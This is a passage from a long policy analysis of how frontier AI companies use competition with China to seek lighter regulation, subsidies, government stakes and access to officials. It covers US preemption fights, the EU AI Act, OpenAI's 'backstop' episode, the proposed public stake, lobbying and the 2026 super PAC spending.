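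The March 2026 framework went a little further by advising Congress not to require licences for training data. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* explains that the framework would otherwise leave the question to the courts, whereas a draft bill by Senator Blackburn would change the Copyright Act in the rights holders' favour. Blackburn is as hostile to China as anyone in her party, but she also represents Nashville's musicians, and she sided with the rights holders.

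The companies have won a president's sympathy and a recommendation that Congress leave them alone, but not the exception. Judges decide whether training is fair use by weighing four factors in the Copyright Act, such as the effect on the market for the original work, and foreign competition is not among them. This is a weak example of the race argument changing the law, but perhaps the best example of it shaping what an official said, since Trump repeated its specific claim about Chinese developers rather than only expressing a general wish to win.

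### Europe and Mistral

European companies have made a similar argument, usually with America as the rival. In November 2023, when the EU was close to agreeing on its AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France wanted to protect Mistral, a Paris AI company then about seven months old, whose advisers included Cédric O, a former digital minister. President Macron warned that Europe would regulate things it no longer produced or invented.

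The campaign got Mistral part of what it wanted. The final Act kept binding duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. But it exempted many open models from some of the paperwork, and Mistral published open models. Two months after the deal, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also invested in it. Several members of the European Parliament were furious because they had heard for weeks that lighter rules would protect Europe from companies like Microsoft.

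The French position easily passes the first two parts of the test. It also comes closer to passing the third than most American cases do, because Macron did not generally oppose EU technology rules and the French and German governments each had a young company to protect. The champion still lost on the main question, although it won exemptions.

In July 2025 Mistral joined more than 40 European companies in asking for a two-year pause in the Act. The European Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect that August. In November, however, the Commission proposed to delay the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, and the EU later delayed parts of the Act. The Commission's main reasons were that the technical standards companies needed were not ready and that Europe had to become more competitive. The unfinished standards might have forced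 a delay anyway, and the postponed rules were not the ones Mistral had fought in 2023.

### Lenient rules in China

China also practices regulatory forbearance, according to Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, she argues that foreigners focus on how restrictive China's AI rules look and overlook how little they protect the Chinese public. In her view, the rules mainly serve to signal to companies, investors and local officials that Beijing wants the industry to grow. She calls this approach strategically lenient.

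The 2023 rules on generative AI show what she means. The first draft required developers to guarantee that their training data were true and accurate, and set out fines. The final version asked for effective steps to improve the data, dropped the separate schedule of fines, and exempted systems not offered to the public. Regulators were lenient about most other harms but remained strict about political content, which is why Baidu's chatbot had to wait.

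Zhang thinks this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones, but could also lead to accidents before regulators catch up. American companies can fairly cite her view about the advantage in reply to the claim that China regulates AI more tightly than the United States does. Her evidence of what Beijing did is stronger than her evidence of why. China's economy was weak in 2023, and the government wanted investors back after having just spent two years punishing its technology companies, so it had reason to regulate AI lightly even without an American rival.

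### Where the argument won and where it lost

The race argument was most successful with Trump, who adopted it in his order against state laws and in his remarks on copyright, but he probably agreed with the policy already. It failed to persuade Congress twice in 2025, the second time over a defence bill. Three states still passed safety laws, and the EU still regulated general-purpose models. The argument's effect on Newsom's veto, the mildness of the state laws and Europe's later delays cannot be separated from the effects of other causes.

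The strength of the opposition explains the different outcomes of these fights better than the argument does, because companies made the argument in nearly all of them. Preemption failed when its supporters offered child-safety groups, musicians and state governments nothing in return, and it began to attract Democrats in Congress only when it came with audits.

Years after ChatGPT's release, Congress had still not passed a general law on frontier models. This inaction is the largest favour AI companies enjoy, though nobody formally granted it. The race with China may not explain it, since Congress has also failed for decades to pass a general privacy law, where there was no comparable race. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate in September 2026 but still expected the process to be slow. Companies that want no federal law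 seldom need a good argument against one, because most bills fail anyway.

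## Subsidies and government backing

A company that avoids a regulation still bears the losses from its own bad investments. Public support can shift some of those losses to taxpayers, and the share depends on the type of support.

### Who bears the risk

A grant or tax credit costs the government a fixed sum, and the government owes nothing more if the company fails. A loan or a loan guarantee puts the whole amount of the loan at risk. A guarantee is a promise to repay a private lender if the company can't, so the government needs little cash when it signs one. If a rescue is expected but not written into any agreement, there is no fixed limit on what the government might spend.

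| Form of support | What taxpayers could lose | Frontier AI companies | Chipmakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants and tax credits | A fixed sum, even if the company succeeds | General tax breaks; OpenAI asked to share the chipmakers' credit | Received both |
| Public land and fast permits | Little money | On offer for large data centres | Faster permits |
| Purchases | The price, if the product disappoints | Received | Some military orders |
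| Loans and guarantees | Whatever the company cannot repay | The White House ruled out a guarantee | The CHIPS Act allows them |
| Equity | Whatever the government paid for the shares | Discussed with OpenAI | Intel, GlobalFoundries |
| Expectation of rescue | No fixed limit | Officials deny it | Likeliest for Intel |

Chipmakers have received far more government money than frontier AI companies. The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside roughly $52 billion for American chipmaking and created a tax credit worth around $24 billion, according to *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast (Patterson and Mallaby). The Trump administration then began asking for shares in return for such funding, most famously from Intel. By late October 2026, a Cato Institute analyst had counted 40 announced or completed stakes, according to *Trump's Washington Is Now a Shareholder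 in 40 Companies* (Ehsan, 2026). Some of these deals had not been signed, and no agency publishes an official list.

Most government support for frontier AI companies has put little public money at risk. The Pentagon signed contracts with four of them in 2025, and that August OpenAI and Anthropic offered federal agencies their chatbots for $1. A July 2025 executive order opened federal land to large data centres and directed agencies to speed up permits for them. More than thirty states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. A federal tax law from summer 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment at once, which greatly benefits firms that buy hundreds of thousands of chips. But the law applies to every industry, so it is weak evidence that the federal government favours AI.

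Some support reaches AI companies through their suppliers. *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, lists a $1 billion federal loan to restart a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island among the government's favours to AI. The borrower is a power company, which will give Microsoft a new source of power by selling it the electricity for its data centres. Taxpayers bear the loss if the power company can't repay.

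The race argument is better suited to winning public money for chips than for AI models. America depends on Taiwan for the most advanced chips, so officials can argue that a war might cut off the supply. By contrast, nobody can say America is short of AI companies, as Mallaby noted in the podcast.

### The soft budget constraint

The Hungarian economist János Kornai noticed that state factories in planned economies kept operating after years of losses, which their ministries covered with subsidies, tax relief and easy credit. A small shop that has to stop spending when its money runs out has what Kornai called a hard budget constraint. The factories had a soft one, because their managers expected the state to pay and behaved accordingly.

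Later economists worked out why even a sensible government can end up in this position. An invented data centre shows how:

1. The centre costs $10 billion. There is an even chance that demand grows and the centre is worth $18 billion. Otherwise it needs another $4 billion to finish and is then worth only $3 billion.
2. A company that expects no help would abandon the centre in the bad case. It would therefore expect to get back $9 billion on average for its $10 billion, and it wouldn't build.
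3. Suppose the company builds anyway and demand disappoints. Officials can spend $4 billion to finish a centre worth $3 billion. If they think the jobs and the lead over China are worth another $2 billion, they pay.
4. A company that foresees this expects $10.5 billion on average, because it keeps the finished centre in the bad case. So it builds.

The company gains half a billion dollars on average, while taxpayers spend $2 billion. The government would do better to announce beforehand that it will never pay, but nobody would believe it, because paying looks worthwhile once the centre is half built.

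The race argument matters in the third step because it can raise the value officials place on the country's lead. If they valued the jobs and the lead at less than $1 billion, they would let the project fail, and the company would know that. Competition among American laboratories makes a rescue less necessary, because if Google could take over the building and hire the staff, the country could keep its lead without one.

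### What an unspoken guarantee is worth

Lenders also charge a firm less if they expect the government to rescue it. Suppose a firm wants to borrow $10 billion, and lenders ask for 9 per cent a year because they worry it might fail. If they are sure the government would repay them, they accept 5 per cent, and the firm saves $400 million a year. Ten years of those savings are worth about $3.1 billion in today's money. If lenders see a 50 per cent chance of a rescue, they ask for about 7 per cent, and the firm still saves about $200 million a year.

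This saving is a subsidy, even if the government never pays out. Lenders charged the extra 4 percentage points to cover a roughly 1 in 27 chance each year of losing everything. Taxpayers now carry that risk and get nothing for it, and Congress has not voted on it.

The gap is usually smaller in practice. Wayne Passmore, an economist at the Federal Reserve, estimated in 2005 that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies chartered by Congress, borrowed at rates about 0.4 percentage points lower because lenders expected the government to back them. On $10 billion of debt, that would save $40 million a year. A young company with heavy losses has more to gain, because lenders would have thought Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac fairly safe even without government backing. The lenders' expectation proved correct in 2008, when the government took control of both companies and made sure that their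 ordinary creditors were paid in full.

The best-known evidence that political ties help companies get government bailouts is *Political Connections and Corporate Bailouts* (2006), by Mara Faccio, Ronald Masulis and John McConnell. It compared each of 450 politically connected companies in 35 countries with an unconnected company of similar size in the same country and industry. A company counted as connected if a top manager or large shareholder was a member of parliament or a minister, or was close to a leading politician or party. Between 1997 and 2002, governments bailed out about 11 per cent of the connected companies and 4 per cent of the others. Among the bailed-out companies, the connected ones performed worse than the unconnected ones, both at the time of the bailout and afterwards.

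That is a large difference, and the last finding suggests that governments rescued connected firms they would otherwise have let fail. But connected firms may differ from their matched peers in ways that size and industry don't capture, such as how many voters they employ. The study period also includes the Asian financial crisis, when bailouts were unusually common. And a political connection is different from champion status. Altman can get a meeting with the president, but he holds no office, and the study did not test whether that kind of access is enough to make a bailout more likely.

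### The "backstop" remark

OpenAI came close to asking for a guarantee in autumn 2025. In late October it wrote to the White House science office to ask that the chipmakers' tax credit also cover AI data centres, their servers and equipment for the electricity grid. The credit covers 35 per cent of what chipmakers invest in American factories. If the whole cost of a $10 billion data centre qualified, the credit would cost the Treasury $3.5 billion.

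According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*, the letter also asked for "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees" to expand industrial capacity. OpenAI presented this help for manufacturers as a way to counter China.

On 5 November Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told the *Wall Street Journal* that a federal "backstop" could make it cheaper to finance the company's chips. She withdrew the word within hours. The next day David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout. He doubted anyone had asked for one, but said the government did want to make it easier to get permits and generate power, according to the blog post *David Sacks Responds To OpenAI*, which quotes him.

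Altman then wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that "lose in the market" (Bloomberg, *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI*, 2025). He said the company had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories. On 7 November officials told Bloomberg that a backstop was not under consideration.

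The Blaze's *Trump tech czar slams OpenAI scheme for federal 'backstop' on spending*, like other criticism, treated the October letter as proof that Altman was contradicting himself. The letter showed that OpenAI wanted public money, but it asked for a tax credit, which isn't a bailout. The company would receive the tax credit for building, whether or not it was in trouble, and taxpayers would lose at most 35 per cent. Altman's denial did not withdraw the request for the credit.

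The refusal is decent evidence that the race argument has limits, because an administration that had made American dominance in AI its official aim rejected a guarantee within a day. But refusing was easy, because private investors were still giving OpenAI all the money it needed. Kornai's problem arises when a company is about to fail and officials must decide whether to let it. Sacks had also left his post by June 2026, when Trump was talking about owning part of the industry.

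### Five per cent of OpenAI

Altman first suggested giving the government shares in OpenAI in a conversation with Trump in early 2025. In April 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a share of the growth AI brings. At the start of July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed handing over 5 per cent of the company. At the $852 billion valuation of its latest funding round, that stake would be worth $42.6 billion.

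The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake* describes a plan for all the leading American developers to put 5 per cent of their shares into a common fund. The fund would be modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a dividend. Talks about the plan were at a "conceptual" stage.

Trump liked the idea. He said in June that if Americans shared in AI's success, "they're going to like it better", according to Semafor. His cabinet had not agreed on a design. *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the government's new investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund.

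Other companies were much less interested. Mueller found executives at Microsoft and Meta unreceptive, and Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was not in talks about giving up shares, though Anthropic has proposed similar investment accounts. The transfer would probably need an act of Congress, and several senators were sceptical. Mueller also quotes Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, who doubted that the companies would pay dividends "for a very long time". Until they did, citizens would get money only if the fund sold shares.

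On 9 July Altman said that the reports of a 5 per cent offer contained "a lot of inaccuracies" (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*), but he did not deny the talks. In late August commentators were still discussing the fund as a proposal. In October the government announced four more stakes, in two fusion companies, a chip company and a minerals company.

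### Payment, insurance or both

If OpenAI donated the shares, it would transfer wealth to the government and receive no cash, so it is odd that some critics call the plan a bailout. Fortune (2026) argued that a stake in companies losing tens of billions of dollars is a bailout and not a wealth fund. That would be true if the government bought new shares, because the company would get the cash.

The shareholders might still gain. They would own 95 per cent of the company instead of all of it, so they would break even if the gift raised the company's total value by about 5.3 per cent, or $45 billion. Government contracts, cheaper loans and fewer delays to new models could all contribute.

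Mallaby thinks the stake is mainly a signal to investors, before OpenAI goes public, that Washington is on Altman's side and will help him win business. He points to reports that, after the government bought a stake in Intel, Lutnick called the heads of other technology companies and urged them to use Intel's chips. His co-host Rebecca Patterson was less convinced, since OpenAI seemed to her to have plenty of access to capital.

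Others see the plan as protection from regulators. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggests that the companies may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty making a profit. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic called the offer a "political move" to win favour, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

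The timing only partly supports that reading. When the 5 per cent figure appeared, the White House had just made OpenAI limit its new GPT-5.6 models to selected partners, so the company had a strong reason to seek its goodwill. But Altman had made his first pitch more than a year earlier, before the government had held up any OpenAI model. The offer was probably both a payment and insurance, but the insurance would be unreliable, because a later president could keep the shares and regulate the company anyway.

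### A regulator with shares

A government that owns part of OpenAI has a financial interest in whether officials let the company release a model. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, warned in Quartz that a stake could make the government "less willing to impose, or enforce, safety rules" that would reduce the value of its investment.

A 5 per cent stake would give the government a modest direct interest. If delaying a model cut OpenAI's value by 2 per cent, the public fund would lose about $850 million, or $2.50 for each American. The Treasury already has a larger interest in the company's future through the 21 per cent federal tax on corporate profits. But lost tax revenue shows up years later and may go unnoticed, whereas a listed company's share price can fall within minutes of a regulator's announcement. The officials who manage the fund would have to explain its losses.

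If only OpenAI gave the government shares, officials could raise the value of the government's holding by going easy on OpenAI or being hard on Anthropic. OpenAI would then be much closer to a national champion. If every leading laboratory gave 5 per cent, officials would have no financial reason to favour one over another, but they would have a reason to avoid rules that burden all the laboratories.

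Government ownership could also make a rescue more likely, because officials who let the company fail would be writing off a public asset. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked the White House to promise not to bail out OpenAI or its competitors. Quartz notes that a stake that looks like a source of income during a boom could become a financial backstop for the company in a downturn. Ownership might also lead allies to question whether OpenAI is too close to its government to act independently, as America did with Huawei.

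### Compulsory shares and public ownership

Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont, wants the government to take much more. His bill would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. The government would get votes and board seats, and the returns would go to citizens. He argues that the companies built AI on humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should own part of the result.

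In June 2026 Quartz put Anthropic's valuation at $965 billion. Half of Anthropic and half of OpenAI would together be worth about $900 billion, about 21 times as much as the 5 per cent of OpenAI under discussion.

Trump said that he and Sanders "aren't that far apart" on the economics (Axios, *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*, 2026), but their plans would affect control very differently. With half the votes, the government could block a dangerous release from inside the company, without passing a rule. It would also bear half of any fall in the company's value, making its conflict of interest ten times as large as with a 5 per cent stake. The effect on public safety would depend on whom the government put on the board.

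Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) that the government should take over the two companies if investors abandon them. They say the companies may never be profitable, because models go out of date within months and Chinese developers give away similar ones. The government would run the research as national laboratories and the data centres as regulated utilities, like waterworks. Executives and investors would get no golden parachute, and researchers would earn civil service pay.

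Taking a company from its shareholders removes much of their reason to gamble on a rescue, but Schneier and Sanders do not say what would happen to the lenders. If the new public owner repaid the companies' debts, as happened with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, lenders would still have an implicit guarantee. Saying in advance that the companies are too valuable "to let die" also gives lenders a reason to charge them less interest. The pay cut could drive many researchers to Google or Meta, leaving the government with outdated models.

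### The free-market objection

People who favour free markets object to all of these plans because the state would both regulate the market and take part in it. Michael Bloomberg, the founder of the financial news company, wrote that ownership would give Washington a profit motive and lead to "cronyism" (Roytburg, 2026, *Billionaire Mike Bloomberg warns Trump’s AI ownership plan*). He thinks Americans who want a share of the gains can buy stock once the companies list, and that Congress should change the tax code if AI companies contribute too little. Sacks also opposed government stakes after he left the White House, and called Sanders's version a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

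The objection also applies to help that companies seek by pointing to China. Joe Grogan, a domestic policy adviser in Trump's first term, argued in the Washington Examiner article *Big AI subsidizes the Left — then begs Trump for protection* (2026) that Republicans should not treat the business worries of OpenAI and Anthropic as a national emergency. He accepts that China is a serious rival, but thinks America will beat it through open competition and more energy, not privileges for the leading firms. His article is openly partisan, and much of it complains about the companies' politics.

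Bloomberg fears favouritism of the sort shown by Lutnick's reported calls on behalf of Intel. His advice to buy shares is less persuasive, because it does little for people with no savings, and Mallaby says the poorer half of Americans hold 2.5 per cent of the country's wealth. A tax on profits could raise money for them without giving officials a reason to protect a company's share price. But an unprofitable company would pay nothing, and OpenAI's documents, according to Fortune, projected a $14 billion loss for 2026. Shares can be worth a great deal years before a company owes any tax, so a government that wants the public to benefit soon will find them tempting.

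## Access to officials

Sam Altman suggested a government stake in OpenAI to President Trump in person. Few chief executives could do this, and it shows that he had access, meaning the ability to reach officials and be heard. His access had not led to influence, meaning a change in what officials decide, by late August 2026, when the stake was still only a proposal.

A meeting can change a decision, but officials may have already made up their minds, or may use the meeting to press the company, as Lutnick reportedly did when he promoted Intel's chips. Companies also seek meetings because they are in trouble. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised subjects including its dispute with the Pentagon with lawmakers in early 2026. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that the company's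 lobbyists met officials at the White House and the Commerce Department in the next quarter. The Commerce Department still restricted two of Anthropic's models that June.

Federal rulemaking gives a rough idea of how often being heard changes policy, because agencies must consider public comments before they issue a rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. When an agency cited a comment, it left the binding text unchanged about two thirds of the time. Agencies often cited well-resourced groups only to reject their requests, which the study explains as a way to make rules easier to defend in court. But a written comment is a weaker form of access than a private meeting, and other research finds that businesses influence final rules more than other commenters do.

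### Advisers and appointees

In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on AI to advise the government on AI and defence. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, chaired it, and its 15 members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. According to Transformer, the commission's 2021 report called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and build closer ties with commercial suppliers, and for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

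The commission got some of what it asked for. The October 2022 export controls covered chipmaking equipment, but the Pentagon's AI budget request rose only from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In December 2022 the Pentagon split a cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion among the same four companies. They were also the largest American cloud providers, so they would have been the obvious candidates even without the commission.

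Rivalry with China helped create this access, since it was a large part of why Congress wanted the advice. It explains less of Schmidt's own access, because he had chaired a Pentagon advisory board since 2016, the year before China published its AI plan.

Several officials in Trump's second administration came from technology companies or firms that invest in them. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, had invested in Palantir, which sells data software to the military, and in Meta, Amazon and xAI. Sriram Krishnan, another AI adviser there, had been a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, came from Scale AI, a supplier of training data and a defence contractor. Vice President JD Vance had worked at an investment firm belonging to Peter Thiel, who later gave $15 million to support his 2022 Senate campaign.

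Political ties explain these appointments better than the race with China does. Sacks held a fundraiser for Trump in 2024, and Kratsios had served in Trump's first administration. The most likely exception is Jacob Helberg, an adviser to Palantir's chief executive who became an under secretary of state. He was known in Washington for warning about China, though he had also given $1 million to help elect Trump.

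President Biden's administration drew on a different network. Transformer links the administration's thinking on AI to RAND and a Georgetown University research centre, both of which received money from Open Philanthropy. That foundation, which is concerned with global catastrophes, once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the magazine discloses. The network's ideas carried more weight because of fear that China might reach human-level AI first, so the race argument can get officials to listen to safety advocates as well as to companies.

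Samm Sacks, a scholar of Chinese technology policy, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. But she warned in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) that the tactic stops working when people use it for everything.

### Gifts, trips and commissions

Trump's 2025 inauguration fund raised a record $239 million. Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta gave $1 million each, as did Altman and Palantir's Alex Karp personally. Those eight gifts made up about 3 per cent of the total, and companies with no part in the AI race also gave, so money was enough to get this access. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), from the Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on political money, treats the gifts as bids for favour. If so, Meta's gift did not stop the Federal Trade Commission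 from taking it to trial three months after the inauguration over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp.

Companies can reach congressional staff more cheaply. In May 2026 the ITI Institute, the charitable arm of a technology trade association, flew a dozen aides to Austin for three days of tours, dinners and briefings with companies including Google, Nvidia and Dell. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that the guests included senior lawyers from the House subcommittee that oversees AI and aides to two leaders of the House Democrats' AI task force. Four days after the aides returned, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published their draft AI bill, which the trade association praised.

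The draft ran to 269 pages, so its drafters must have written nearly all of it before the trip, although the timing looks suspicious. The aides had more chance to help the companies afterwards, when the sponsors revised the bill, but the version introduced in July blocked fewer state laws than the draft, the opposite of what the association wanted. Trade associations in many industries pay for trips like this one, and it would probably have gone ahead without Chinese competition.

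On 13 June 2025 the Army Reserve swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, who had left OpenAI. They were to advise the Army part-time, and the Army said they would stay out of projects that could profit their companies. Three days later the Pentagon announced its contract with OpenAI. Within about a month it gave equally large contracts to Anthropic, Google and xAI, which had nobody in the new unit, so Weil's commission probably wasn't why OpenAI got its contract. The Army wanted the executives more for their expertise than for their wealth, and military competition with China presumably increased its interest in them.

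Jobs after government may matter more than part-time commissions. Fortune reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had hired Dan Driscoll two months after he resigned as Army secretary, the post he held when the four joined. Nothing suggests that Driscoll did OpenAI any favours in office, but an official who hopes for such a job has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

### Lobbying

Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61 per cent more than a year earlier.

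Anthropic and OpenAI, the two youngest companies, have quickly increased their lobbying spending. Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending* (2025) reported that Anthropic spent $910,000 and OpenAI's for-profit company spent $620,000 in the second quarter of 2025. A year later, Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, according to Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Across the whole economy, lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).

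Competition with China explains only part of this lobbying. Anthropic has lobbied on it and on export controls, but OpenAI's lobbying subjects in early 2026 were copyright, cybersecurity and computing infrastructure, and Meta's included privacy and children's safety. Companies facing so many possible laws would hire lobbyists anyway, and they can easily afford to. The $1.97 million Anthropic spent on lobbying was about two millionths of its valuation in June 2026.

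Spending is also a poor guide to which companies officials listen to. In July 2025 Axios reported that Nvidia was winning major decisions in Washington while spending less than other technology giants. That month the government agreed to license sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, after Nvidia had defended such sales as a way to keep America ahead. The decision may be the clearest case of a company's version of the race argument having an effect. But Nvidia was worth $4 trillion, and the president would probably have taken a call from its chief executive on any subject.

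### Super PACs and the 2026 midterms

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation in 2026. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Public First, which Anthropic supports, wants stronger safeguards.

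AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) used a different tracker and counted $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from safety advocates and populist critics of AI. A campaigner's claim to POGO that all the money was on the side of no regulation is therefore wrong about election spending.

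| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1m against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15m for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Two groups linked to Leading the Future: $4.8m for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th district | Leading the Future: about $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat). Public First: about $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
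| Montana 1st district | Leading the Future: about $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint conceded |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: about $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |

Neither network has a strong record. Leading the Future helped to defeat Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost. Democrats won control of Congress that night, so many of those Republicans might have lost even if no AI money had been spent in their races. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

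The industry's closeness to Trump had also become a liability. Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against big technology companies, counted 136 races in which Democrats and their allies ran advertisements about holding the industry to account (*The AI Election*, 2026). The most common themes were the cost of living and "pay-to-play Washington". Companies that had bought goodwill from Republicans now had to deal with a Democratic Congress.

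Super PACs can influence lawmakers without winning close races, because lawmakers may avoid certain votes for fear of becoming the next target. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, thinks the cryptocurrency industry got much of its power in Congress from this fear. The industry's main network claimed to have backed the winner in about 92 per cent of its races. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. White expects lawmakers to fear the cryptocurrency groups less after their losses, but Leading the Future still had just over $20 million.

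The cryptocurrency industry built its network before the AI industry did, and spent more, without a national race to justify it. This suggests that this kind of power does not depend on competition with China. Leading the Future promises to oppose policies that would let China overtake America, but its advertisements against Bores attacked his former job at Palantir, apparently because it expected voters to care more about that.

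Some technology money pays for messages about China. Capelouto cites a WIRED report that a group backed by technology figures paid influencers to make videos presenting China as a technological threat. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran similar television and Facebook advertisements in 2025. These campaigns try to change what voters want so that officials hear the race argument from people other than lobbyists.

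### What policy experts saw

The best-known study of these channels, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, predates most of this spending. In January and February 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, including a congressional staffer, academics and people at think tanks. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most.

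| Channel | Interviews that named it as important |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: shaping which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy: meetings, dinners and other lobbying | 13 |
| Funding and shaping academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Social or technical status | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Companies make the race argument through the first channel. One expert described them telling officials that America must avoid regulation to win an "AI arms race" with China. Another expert said meetings reveal little about influence because politicians feel they have to meet lobbyists to avoid seeming to snub them.

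Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy, although many worried about the industry's influence. The counts measure how many experts considered a channel important, which may differ from how well it works. The sample was small and not random, and the ranking is dated. Only four experts named donations as important, but by September 2026 AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and groups that do not disclose their donors, according to the Campaign Legal Center.

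*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looked for 27 patterns of corporate influence in 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits, and found 249 cases. The most common were arguments, such as "regulation stifles innovation", and attempts to get around existing laws. This supports Wei and colleagues' emphasis on agenda-setting, but news articles report many public arguments and few private meetings, so the method was likely to find more of the arguments.

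### Knowledge that only the companies have

Officials have good reason to meet these companies, because only a developer sees how a model behaves during training, what its unpublished tests found and which accidents it has had. An official who refused all contact would write worse rules. But as *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out, the companies that supply this expertise have interests of their own. A congressional expert told Wei and colleagues that former officials working for a cryptocurrency exchange had given Congress helpful information mixed with points that suited their employer.

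Officials have less need of companies for published research. Tran and colleagues examined the evidence in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses contained less evidence than others, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study counted citations, so it could not measure what companies know from their own unpublished work, which is the knowledge officials most need from them and the hardest for outsiders to check.

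Officials can make the exchange safer by checking what companies tell them. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical staff in government, and reporting requirements that let officials verify companies' information. The Commerce Department's testing centre could do some of this checking with a much bigger budget. Independent researchers could also help if they had public money and computing power instead of depending on the companies for them.

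Another expert thought the most important time to bring in outside groups was before anyone had drafted a law, because the first draft determines so much of what follows. Publishing lists of meetings would show who had met with officials, but most of the experts doubted transparency would be enough. Stricter limits on moving between government and industry would reduce officials' temptation to please a future employer. They would also make it harder for the government to hire engineers, who could earn much more at the companies and might not want to give up the chance of going back.

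## What it means to discipline a champion: AT&T and Alibaba

A government that has to ask a company how its technology works will find it hard to discipline that company, but it can still do it. For most of the twentieth century, hardly anyone outside AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, understood its network, and the Pentagon depended on it. The US government still made AT&T split up in 1982.

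### Four powers

Discipline takes four separate powers, and a government can have some of them without the others.

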